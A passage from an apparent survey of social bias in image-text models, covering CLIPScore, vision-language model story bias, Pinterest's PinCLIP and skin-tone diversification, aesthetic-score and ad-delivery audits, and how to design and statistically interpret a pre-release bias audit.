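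Researchers have not established which component is responsible for the bias. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one part of a model at a time on pictures that contradict stereotypes. They then measured how much the model's accuracy at identifying gender differed between men and women in VisoGender's pictures of two people. For CLIP, retraining the text encoder reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.17, and retraining the image encoder reduced it to 0.08. In PaliGemma 2, which writes text, they found more bias on the language side. However, the bias did not necessarily begin in the part that responds best to retraining.

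Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether a photograph showed a male nurse, then swapped the gender in the question. They replaced the activity of one layer at a time with a blend that included its activity for the original question. Layers in the language model affected the answer most, but intervening in the image layers worked better for reducing bias in LLaVA-1.5. Across six layers, the correlation between a layer's effect on the answer and the bias reduction from intervening in it was only 0.33. Because the gender cue was in the question and not the picture, the first result is weak evidence of how a model reacts to a person's appearance.

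### When CLIP grades the caption

CLIP can influence captions even if the captioning system doesn't contain it, because developers use CLIPScore to grade the captions. CLIPScore is based on cosine similarity alone, so any stereotyped association in CLIP can raise or lower the grade.

Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested CLIPScore on 92,049 pictures of people covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each picture had two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is an editor" and "a man who is an editor". The team measured how often the correct caption got the higher score. For 55% of the concepts, accuracy differed significantly between pictures of men and pictures of women. CLIPScore was more accurate on pictures of women for "makeup artist" and "necklace", and on pictures of men for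 "miner" and "basketball".

The team then took captions from FIBER, a captioning model, and corrected those that named the wrong gender. CLIPScore scored the uncorrected version higher in 53.7% of comparisons. The pictures that FIBER got wrong may be unusually ambiguous, and for captions about objects CLIPScore scored the corrected version higher 60.3% of the time. Still, CLIPScore did no better than chance on the gender captions, so developers can't rely on it to identify which model gets gender right more often.

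When the researchers further trained FIBER to maximise CLIPScore, gender errors on their pictures rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. They also report a significant rise on COCO, from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Adding CIDEr, which counts phrases shared with human captions, to CLIPScore removed the measured bias from the scores. This was almost guaranteed in this test because the human captions contained the correct gender. CIDEr can't be used on pictures that nobody has captioned.

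CLIPScore can also reward stereotypes in generated pictures, a risk it shares with aesthetic and preference scorers. Suppose pictures of men average a score of *m* for the prompt "doctor" and pictures of women average *w*. An image generator that shows men in a share *p* of its pictures then has an average score of

$$S(p)=p\,m+(1-p)\,w$$

If *m* is larger than *w*, the generator scores highest by showing only men. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) found this pattern in pictures of medical professionals. Men scored 0.02 higher than women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". Showing only male doctors instead of an even split would therefore add 0.01 to the average score, and showing only female nurses would add about 0.03. The paper puts the stereotyped generator's total advantage at over 5%.

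Both prompts used the same pictures, so a general preference for pictures of one gender can't explain the result, though differences in clothing might. The team's remedy is to compare each picture with "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score. This made the average roughly independent of the gender mix, but the user has to know in advance which groups to name.

### Refusals and neutral descriptions

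Many current chat models decline to guess things about people in photographs, which makes older bias tests hard to use. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran 300 prompts from each of four such tests, with questions such as who in a picture is more intelligent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no usable answer to 81% to 100% of them, and GPT-5 to 49% to 97%. Three open models had rates of 35% to 94%. Declining is often the right response, since a photograph doesn't show who is more intelligent. But a test that uses only the remaining answers can't establish whether a model treats groups differently elsewhere.

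The researchers instead attached a FairFace portrait, presented it as the user's own photograph, and requested something unrelated to the person in it, such as a story about an imaginary character. None of the models refused. The researchers then compared the characters' jobs and other traits between groups of users, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100.

| Model | Story bias, gender | Story bias, race |
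|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 |

All 20 models tested showed differences. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for men, and nurses in stories for women. The four proprietary models scored lower on average than the 16 open ones (19.0 versus 29.3). Safety training alone doesn't explain the gap, because Gemma 3 had it and often scored worse than models without it.

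The other two tasks produced much smaller differences. In one, the models explained technical terms, and another language model judged which user had received the more technical explanation. With 100 comparisons per term, chance alone would give a gender score of about 4, so the scores of 2 to 4 that most models received are weak evidence of bias. InternVL3 14B's score of 14.4 is much stronger evidence. The third task was a multiple-choice exam, where GPT-5's gender score was only 0.5.

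A model's bias on one task barely predicted its bias on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A score from the model's image encoder alone is therefore unlikely to predict its bias on every task. The story test also can't show where the bias comes from. A model might recognise a woman in the photograph, make the character a woman to match, and then choose "nurse" purely from associations in its language model.

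Ordinary captions can conceal a model's gender bias. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four open models more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used gender-neutral language. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers men. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four usually chose "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. They labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, though 92% of American hairdressers are women.

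The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with gendered words. For some jobs, such as babysitter, the representation was closer to female words, but the model answered "male". The output can therefore contradict an association inside the model as well as repeat it. For an app that only writes neutral descriptions, the forced guess overstates what users would see. The guess matters more if the app has to fill in a gender field or choose a pronoun.

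## Recommendation and ranking systems

A recommender chooses items, such as the pictures on a home page, for a user who may not have typed a query. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main stages of a large system. Retrieval narrows a collection of up to billions of items to about 100 to 1,000 candidates. Ranking then orders them, usually by predicting how likely the user is to click, save or buy each one.

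Image embeddings can affect both retrieval and ranking. In retrieval, the system can use the image a user is viewing as a search query, so an association in the embeddings can directly change which images become candidates.

A ranking model uses the embedding as one input among many. It learns from past behaviour how much each input matters, so it could amplify an association or ignore it. Embeddings also help with the "cold-start" problem, where a new item has no clicks to learn from. The system can treat a new picture much like older pictures with similar embeddings. Any association probably has the most influence on new items, because the model has little other information about them.

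### PinCLIP at Pinterest

On Pinterest, people save pictures, called Pins, to themed boards. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the image-text model that the company built for its recommendations. The training set has about 890 million pictures. Around 30% of Pins have a missing or poor title or description, so the team added machine-written captions, keywords and the search queries that had led users to save a picture. They then scored every image-text pair with OpenAI's CLIP and removed those below a threshold.

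Pinterest's PinCLIP learns to match images with text, using SigLIP's loss, and to give similar embeddings to Pins that users save to the same boards. The second task uses about 2.4 billion sampled pairs of Pins. Stereotyped associations could come from the CLIP filter, the machine-written captions, the initial SigLIP text encoder, or the habits of Pinterest's users. An audit of OpenAI's CLIP is weak evidence about PinCLIP because PinCLIP uses Pinterest's own image encoder.

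Pinterest tested the model by adding its embeddings to the ranking models for some users and comparing them with a control group.

| Part of Pinterest | Change in saves, all Pins | Change in saves, Pins under 28 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Home feed | +0.91% | +5.02% |
| Related Pins | +1.84% | +14.15% |
| Search | +0.96% | +15.35% |

The share of ads that users clicked rose by 5.02%, and clicks on ads less than 14 days old rose by 8.67%. Using PinCLIP to find candidates for Related Pins raised site-wide saves by 0.36%. The gains were much larger for new items, which fits the idea that embeddings matter most for items without click history.

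These averages, such as the 15% rise in saves of new Pins, don't show whether pictures of some groups of people gained more than pictures of others. Beal and colleagues report no test of social bias, though the company may have run one. A simple test would compare the people pictured in the Pins that the two groups of users saw in these same experiments.

There is little direct evidence that CLIP's associations affect recommendations. To provide it, researchers would have to measure an association in the embeddings, change it, and check whether the recommendations changed. The PinCLIP experiments measured only engagement. Other studies show that recommenders can be skewed, or that a company can correct the skew, but they don't trace the skew to an image-text model.

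### Diversifying results by skin tone

Pinterest began diversifying its results by skin tone years before PinCLIP. Silva and colleagues describe a computer vision model that estimates the range of skin tones visible in each Pin. This estimate describes the picture, not the user, and the company does not use it to train its ranking models. Pinterest diversifies beauty and fashion content in search, related products and a new user's first home feed. The team chose these areas partly because users often added words about skin tone to such searches.

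Their main measure, Div@k, is the share of queries for which every skin-tone range appears at least once in the top *k* results:

$$\text{Div@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\prod_{d\in D}\mathbf{1}[d\in R_k(q)]$$

*Q* is the set of queries, *D* the set of skin-tone ranges and *R<sub>k</sub>(q)* the top *k* results for query *q*. The bracketed term is 1 if range *d* appears in those results and 0 otherwise, so a query scores 0 if any range is missing. Pictures without visible skin don't count towards *k*, which the team set at 10.

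Pinterest first used a method called round-robin, which splits the ranked Pins into one list per skin-tone range, then takes the best remaining Pin from each list in turn. The method runs quickly, but it doesn't account for how much better one Pin is than another once both are above a minimum score.

The company later moved to a determinantal point process (DPP), which weighs the quality of a set of Pins against their similarity. For a set *Y*, it tries to maximise

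$$2\theta\sum_{i\in Y}u_i+\log\det(S_Y)$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the ranking model's score for Pin *i*, and *S<sub>Y</sub>* is a table of the Pins' similarities, which in this case depend on skin tone. The determinant, det, shrinks as the Pins become more alike. A larger *θ* gives more weight to the scores.

Suppose the list contains one Pin, and the next could be a Pin with the same skin tone (similarity 0.9) or one with a different skin tone (similarity 0.1). The determinants are 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. To be chosen, the Pin with the same skin tone must score about 0.83 higher than the other when *θ* is 1, but only 0.17 higher when *θ* is 5.

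Round-robin greatly increased diversity in live experiments:

| Part of Pinterest | Change in Div@k | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +250% | Positive |
| Related products | +270% | Neutral |
| New users' home feed | +650% | Neutral |

Replacing round-robin with DPP in related products slightly reduced diversity, but the proportion of users who bought something rose by 1.3%, and clicks and saves rose by more than 5%. So the company could show a wider range of people without losing engagement, at least for fashion and beauty.

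Ranking can only reorder the candidates it receives, so the team also changed retrieval. In search, requiring a minimum share of candidates from chosen groups raised diversity by a further 14%. In related products, reserving candidates for each skin-tone range raised diversity by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1%, in relative terms, in the final results. Neither change can help if the collection lacks suitable pictures.

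The percentages are hard to interpret because Silva and colleagues don't give the starting values. An increase of 250% could mean going from 2% of queries to 7%, or from 20% to 70%. Div@k is also a lenient measure. With four skin-tone ranges, seven pictures from one range and one from each of the others would count as fully diverse. The team also tracked normalised entropy, which would reveal such an imbalance.

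Diversification corrects the output directly, so a company can use it without first finding what caused the skew. But a page of fashion pictures diversified by skin tone could still show only young, thin women.

### Whose pictures an aesthetic score favours

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, one of the CLIP-based scorers that Xu tested, rates pictures from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited it on web pictures and two art collections. They focused on pictures that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" pictures. About 625,000 of the 1.2 billion pictures in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset score that high.

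The audit compared how often words about groups appeared in captions above and below the cut-off, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{P(\text{word and score}\geq 6.5)}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{score}\geq 6.5)}$$

The value is positive if pictures whose captions contain the word pass more often than average, and negative if they pass less often. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Pictures whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. The CLIP filter used in DataComp also excluded LGBTQ+ content more often.

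The words "woman" and "women" appeared in 15,706 captions above the cut-off, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. These counts matter because a common word and a very rare one can have the same PMI. "White" and "Latino" both scored −0.95, but "White" appeared in 9,617 captions above the cut-off and "Latino" in 26.

These results describe captions rather than the people shown. A search for "white" also finds white dresses and white flowers, and many pictures of men have captions that give a name or job instead of the word "man". The gap between "woman" and "man" could also reflect the kinds of pictures captioned with each word, such as studio portraits and news photographs. In Xu's experiment on real faces, the predictor's choices showed no significant preference for lighter or darker skin.

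Taylor and colleagues say the predictor reproduces the "male gaze" of western art, in which artists paint women to please male viewers. The caption results fit that reading, but the painting results fit it less well. On WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly modern western works, three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

Realism seems to matter more. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. No abstract painting scored 6.5 or more.

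For other cultures, the audit used 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. The table uses the lower threshold of 6, which more works reach.

| Museum department | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 4.1% |
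| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude from their audit that the predictor is biased toward western art, but they partly acknowledge that much of the difference in scores is probably between flat, realistic pictures and photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative art scored about as low as African art, and Greek and Roman art scored lower still. Comparing paintings with paintings would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a filter based on these scores would remove nearly all the African and Islamic works.

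The predictor learned from three sets of ratings:

| Source | Pictures | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web pictures | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

Most pictures in the two smaller sets had only one rater. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, while the other raters said how much they liked a picture. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the model's design by looking at its results and gave the three sets equal weight because that suited his taste.

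This history makes a narrow Western taste unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the preferences. The predictor's only input is CLIP embeddings, which could also contribute. Retraining it on the same embeddings with ratings from other countries would help to separate the two influences.

### Who sees an advertisement depends on who is in it

Advertising systems also decide which users see a picture. Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space for an ad. An ad's chance of winning depends partly on Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond, so two users in the same target audience can see different ads.

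In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested whether the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. They bought ads that were identical except for the photograph, and ran them at the same time with the same budget and the same balanced audience. The 100 stock photographs were balanced by apparent race, gender and age.

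Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the team used public voter records that list voters' self-reported race. They targeted one copy of each ad at White voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and another copy at the reverse. They could then infer a viewer's race from the state where Facebook delivered the ad.

| Person pictured | Black viewers | Female viewers | Viewers aged 45 or over |
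|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.8% | 53.0% | 78.9% |
| White | 56.3% | 50.8% | 72.2% |
| Female | 64.1% | 50.5% | 78.6% |
| Male | 65.4% | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| Child | 65.1% | 59.4% | 72.5% |

Ads with pictures of women did not reach more women, partly because Facebook showed many of the ads picturing younger women to men over 55. The evidence of a skew comes from comparing ads, since the fact that more than half of the viewers were Black could also reflect differences in how much each group uses Facebook and how many other advertisers compete for them.

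To control for clothes, lighting and pose, the team repeated the test with computer-generated faces that varied mainly in apparent race, gender and age. In an audience aged 44 and under, 81% of the people who saw pictures of Black adults were Black, compared with 50% of those who saw pictures of White adults. The control was imperfect because changing a male face to a female one tended to make the smile bigger.

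The team then placed these faces in ads for 11 kinds of job. The audience for a lumber job ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a White man. Across all the jobs, showing a Black woman instead of a White woman raised the Black share of the audience by 14.1 percentage points. The effect was smaller for men, and the pictured person's gender had no significant effect on the gender of the audience.

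An employer's choice of pictures can therefore affect who hears about a job. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) uses the lumber figures to estimate that running two ads with White men and one with a Black man would reach an audience that is 63% White and 37% Black. This estimate is based on one job and is not a measurement of a real campaign.

A later experiment on Instagram suggests that the cropping of a picture can affect who sees an ad as much as the person pictured does. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) tested 24 ads showing people with light or dark complexions, in cropped and uncropped versions, and 34,419 people saw them. Women made up 52.5% of viewers for the cropped pictures of people with dark complexions and 39.2% for those with light complexions. For the uncropped pictures, the shares were 80.3% and 84.4%. Cropping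 changed the share of women far more than complexion did, and it reversed the direction of the complexion effect.

These experiments show a link between the group pictured in an ad and the group that sees it. They don't reveal how Meta, which owns both services, represents pictures, or test for a stereotyped association between a picture and a word. Meta's systems could have learned the link from users' behaviour without any image-text model.

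Correcting skewed ad delivery can make ads more expensive. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences in who sees housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these differences but raised the price advertisers paid per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers' alternative increased exposure for all groups and lowered costs.

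### Removing demographic signals from user profiles

A recommender also represents each user as a list of numbers, learned from what that person has watched, saved or bought. Some developers try to reduce the information about gender or age in these lists, then train a classifier to predict the attribute from them to test the result. If the classifier does no better than chance, they assume that the recommendations treat groups alike.

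Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested that assumption on film ratings from about 6,000 users and on synthetic data. They measured how well a classifier could predict a user's gender and age from the user's representation, and separately from the top 40 recommendations. They reported AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

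Removing demographic signals made the recommendations more alike. But models with the same AUC for their representations could have quite different AUCs for their recommendations, so representation AUC was a poor way to choose between models. In the film data, the AUC for recommendations fell to about 0.5 while the AUC for representations was still around 0.6. Some information about gender and age remained in the representations without affecting the top 40.

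Vassøy and colleagues treat the AUC for representations as an upper limit on how much the recommendations can reveal. In practice, this limit is only as reliable as the classifier, because one that has memorised its training examples may score 0.5 on new users even when the representations still contain the signal.

Equal treatment can also produce unequal recommendations. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men have seen a popular film. A system that recommends the film to everyone who hasn't seen it will recommend it to 40% of women and 70% of men. Vassøy and colleagues observed this effect in a simple baseline that recommends the most popular items.

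The study used no images, so it isn't direct evidence about CLIP. Like the captioning studies, it gives a reason to test a recommender's output even after a developer has removed gender or race from its embeddings.

### Could clicks reinforce a skew?

Recommenders learn from clicks on the items they show, which could create a feedback loop. This remains a hypothesis for image-text embeddings. If an association in the embeddings caused one group's pictures to be shown less often, those pictures would get fewer clicks, and the next version of the model would learn to rank them lower.

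Whether a skew would grow depends on how the system uses clicks. Suppose one group's pictures fill 60% of places and another's fill 40%, and users click on both equally often when shown them. If the next model ranks by clicks per view, the groups tie and the skew disappears. If it assigns places in proportion to total clicks, the split stays at 60 to 40. If it favours heavily clicked pictures more strongly, for example in proportion to the square of their clicks, the larger group's share rises to 69% after one round and about 84% after two.

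Evidence supports some of the steps. PinCLIP learns directly from which Pins users save together, so users' behaviour shapes its embeddings. When Pinterest diversified related products, the Pins that users engaged with also became more diverse in skin tone, which shows that exposure affects the data a later model could learn from. Silva and colleagues suggest that this could start a beneficial loop, but leave testing it to future work.

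*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) describes how the same process could work in advertising, but does not measure it. If one group responds more to a certain picture, the platform may learn to show that picture mainly to that group.

Clicks on an ad can't explain all of the skew in who sees it. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that a Facebook ad's picture could affect who saw it from the start of its run, before many people had responded. The researchers infer that Facebook classifies pictures automatically and uses the results to estimate an ad's relevance. Those estimates may come from clicks on earlier ads, so the finding doesn't rule out a feedback loop across ads. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) also found that, with a roughly gender-balanced audience, the people who saw ads for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those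 who saw ads for AI jobs were 66% men.

A company could test for a feedback loop by training two copies of a ranking model, one on clicks from its normal results and one on clicks from results shown in random order. If the first copy ranked one group's pictures lower than the second did, and the gap widened with each round of retraining, that would be good evidence of a loop.

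## How to design an audit before release

A company about to release a product can't run every test in the literature, and most published results describe other models and pictures, so it needs an audit designed for its own product. Suppose the product is a search service for stock photographs. When a designer or publisher types a query, a contrastive image-text model retrieves the 500 closest pictures from several million, and a ranking model orders them by how likely each is to sell. The image-text model also adds keyword tags to new pictures.

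*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can audit its own product before launch. The auditors review the product's purpose and possible harms, find out who built each part, collect the documents, run tests, and then agree with the product team on what to fix. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented clients, one of which wants photo booths that take a picture when people smile. Because the examples are invented, the paper offers no evidence that companies using the procedure release less biased products.

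### Uses and the people they affect

The auditors begin by listing what customers will do with the service. A publisher may need a picture of a nurse for a health article, a recruiter may search for "business leader", and an insurer may search for "thief" to illustrate a leaflet on burglary. The results affect the people who see the article or leaflet, as well as photographers and the models they photograph, who earn money only if customers find their pictures.

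For each use, the auditors write down what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Safety engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis, and Raji and colleagues recommend it for AI products. The right test depends on how common and how harmful the problem is. A tag of "gorilla" on a picture of a Black person would be rare but very harmful, so the auditors should search for pictures that trigger it. A page of search results showing ten male engineers does less harm by itself but may appear thousands of times a day, so the auditors need counts from many searches. Raji and colleagues also recommend including independent experts and members of marginalised groups in the review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

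### Realistic queries

The best source of queries is the log of an earlier version of the service. Customers type "nurse night shift tired" more often than "a photo of a nurse", and the two may give different results. A random sample of the log covers common searches, and the auditors can add rarer, riskier words, such as those for crime, poverty and beauty. The queries should cover every language the service will operate in. For the tagging feature, the auditors should use the product's exact tag list and cut-off, since Agarwal and colleagues found that both can change the result.

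It helps to set aside about a third of the queries until the end. If engineers adjust the ranking until the first set passes, they need new queries to test whether the fix works in general.

The auditors also need a rule for counting people. Wang and colleagues' rule, which leaves mixed groups out of the balance, is simple but ignores what people are doing. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a results page for "construction worker" that includes several genders and skin colours. The men are on modern building sites, while the women appear as toys, clip art, historical nostalgia or bystanders. This page would pass an audit that only counted people, so for occupation queries the auditors should also record whether each person is doing the job.

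### Should auditors label people at all?

Counting requires group labels, and researchers disagree about whether auditors should create them. The best argument for labels is that without them, companies tend to patch the shocking failures that individuals report after release while subtler discrimination stays hidden, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*.

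Their paper is mainly about the risks, however. A label can expose someone to discrimination, misrepresent them, or be used in ways they never agreed to. Collecting labels can also expand surveillance and give companies the power to define what a group is and what counts as treating it unfairly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) adds that guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes, hurt people who are mislabeled, and make the results less valid. For the photo service, the obvious danger is that audit labels become a permanent field in the database, which customers could use to exclude people.

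Human labellers also disagree. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) asked three workers to label each person in a large set of web pictures. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between labellers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | Categories, besides "unsure" | All three workers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
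| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |

Even these figures may overstate how reliable the labels are. About 74% of the workers were American, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that similar backgrounds raised the agreement on ethnicity. Agreement on gender also does not prove that the labels are right, since the workers could choose only "man", "woman" or "unsure".

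Labelling errors can hide a skew. If 70% of the people in the results are men and the labels are wrong for a random tenth of each gender, the auditor will count 66% men. Errors that depend on the setting are worse because they can create a false skew. A labeller who tends to see anyone in a hard hat as a man will count too many men in images of building sites. For labels inferred by software, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) suggests recalculating the disparity under a range of assumed error rates. If the disparity remains at every plausible rate, the auditor can rely on the finding.

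Perceived labels are enough for an audit that measures what a results page portrays. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that labellers can create small, good test sets for cases where discrimination is likely to be based on perceived gender or race. *FACET* (2023) shows a more careful way to do this. Its annotators recorded perceived gender presentation, with an option other than male and female. For each person, three annotators marked whichever of ten skin tones seemed to fit. The paper also warns against using skin tone as a stand-in for race. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that studies rarely analyse how uncertain their skin-tone labels are, so the auditor should keep all three annotators' answers, not just the majority answer.

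The photo service could label a few thousand results for the audit, store the labels apart from the main database, restrict who can see them and delete them on a fixed date. Labelling all of its several million pictures would add risk without improving the audit much.

### Which pictures to test on

The audit needs both the service's own image collection and a balanced set of probe images. Public test sets are a poor substitute for the collection because Ramos and colleagues found that a model's bias ranking can change completely from one kind of picture to another. Computer-generated faces are also a poor substitute for real ones, since image scorers showed skin-tone preferences on generated faces that mostly did not appear on real faces.

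FHIBE, a dataset by Xiang and colleagues, avoids much of the labelling problem for the balanced set. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave consent, reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time. It is too small for fine distinctions, because dividing the pictures by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine pictures.

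Even when an audit's images are balanced across groups of people, the backgrounds may differ between groups. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* reports that even weak blurring of the background drastically changed CLIP's search results and altered which models looked most biased. The auditor can repeat the test with blurred backgrounds. If the skew disappears, the model was probably responding to the background more than to the person.

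### Choosing the methods

No single method covers the whole product, and some need access that only the developer of the model has.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling test | Offensive or skewed labels from a given list | Associations with words not on the list | The model's labels or scores |
| Association test | Systematic differences in similarity | Whether users would notice any effect | Embeddings |
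| Search test, real collection | Skew that users see | Whether the model or the collection causes it | The search box |
| Search test, balanced pictures | Skew that the model adds | Skew in the collection | Embeddings, or a copy of the service that accepts new pictures |
| Counterfactual images | The effect of apparent race or gender alone | Effects of clothing and setting; errors by the image editor | A way to submit pictures |
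| Changes to parts of the model | Which part carries an association | Effects of later ranking stages | The model's weights |
| Training-data audit | Imbalances the model could have learned | How strongly the model learned them | Training pictures and captions |
| Caption test | Stereotypes in generated text | Whether the encoder or the language model causes them | A way to submit pictures |
| Live experiment | Effects of ranking and clicks on real users | Problems that build up slowly | Usage records |

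Most of the audit effort for the photo service should go into the two search tests and a labelling test of the tags. Association tests are useful for comparing candidate models before there is a product to search. The caption test is unnecessary unless the service starts writing descriptions.

### How much skew comes from chance

Suppose the search engine ignores gender and draws from a large pool with as many pictures of men as of women. For ten results, there are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of men and women. Of these, 120 have seven men, 45 have eight, ten have nine and one has ten, for a total of 176. Another 176 have seven or more women. So seven or more of the ten results show the same gender in about 34% of searches (352 of 1,024).

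An auditor who ran 200 queries and flagged every page with a split of seven to three or worse would flag about 69 of them by chance alone. The direction of the splits is more informative than the number of flagged pages. By chance, about half of the flagged pages should favour men, so 60 out of 69 would be strong evidence of a skew. Extreme pages are also informative, because chance should produce nine or more results of one gender in only about 2% of searches, or roughly four of the 200.

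One page of results gives only a rough estimate. If seven of ten results show men, a standard 95% interval for the underlying share of men runs from about 40% to 89%. Running the same query again will return the same pictures, so the auditor has to pool different queries. Suppose 50 occupation queries with ten results each together give 56% men. Treating the 500 results as independent gives an interval of 52% to 60%, which seems to rule out an even split.

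But the results aren't independent, because some queries return more men and others more women. If the underlying share of men varies between queries with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the interval widens to between 49% and 63%, which includes an even split. With 200 queries it would be 53% to 59%. Adding queries therefore narrows the interval much more than collecting more results per query.

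*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a study of image encoders that users can steer with text, shows how an audit can check how much its results depend on the choice of pictures and prompts. The researchers used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples with replacement from both their pictures and their prompts and recalculating the result each time. They also corrected for running 26 main tests, since a few of so many could look significant by luck. All 26 passed when the list of prompts was fixed, but when the prompts varied as well, the weakest effect could no longer be distinguished from zero.

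Pooling results across queries can hide opposite biases. If "nurse" returns nine women and "engineer" returns nine men, the pooled result is evenly split. The auditor should also report separate figures for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, along with the spread across queries.

### Why MaxSkew is never zero

MaxSkew@k doesn't have this cancelling problem, but that also means chance alone pushes it above zero, as it did in the VisoGender test. In the gender-blind search, it averages about 0.21 for ten results, 0.08 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. More groups raise the average, to about 0.3 for 100 results with seven equal racial groups.

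Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same fault in six common measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups. For the variance between *K* groups, they give the size of the error exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here *σ<sub>k</sub>*² is the sampling variance of the accuracy measured for group *k*. Suppose the tagger is 80% accurate for each of eight groups, and the auditor has 50 pictures per group. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 16 points on average, although the true difference is zero.

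The remedy is to estimate the last term and subtract it. A plain bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of random variation. In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, with 100 groups of equal size and equal true accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true variance between groups in all 1,000 runs. Intervals corrected for both layers contained it in 99.7% of runs.

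The chance level of MaxSkew has no equally simple formula, but the auditor can estimate it by shuffling the group labels among all the pictures that could have appeared, recalculating MaxSkew for the same results, and averaging the scores from a thousand shuffles. The audit should report both the real score and the shuffled average. A MaxSkew@10 of 0.25, for example, is only 0.04 above chance if the shuffled average is 0.21.

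### Equal shares, the workforce or the collection?

Every skew score depends on a reference share. Geyik and colleagues say that this share can come from a baseline population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment, so it can't be derived mathematically. For example, if 30% of the people in the results for "engineer" are women, the results match a service whose pictures of engineers show women 30% of the time, but they over-represent women relative to a country where 20% of engineers are women.

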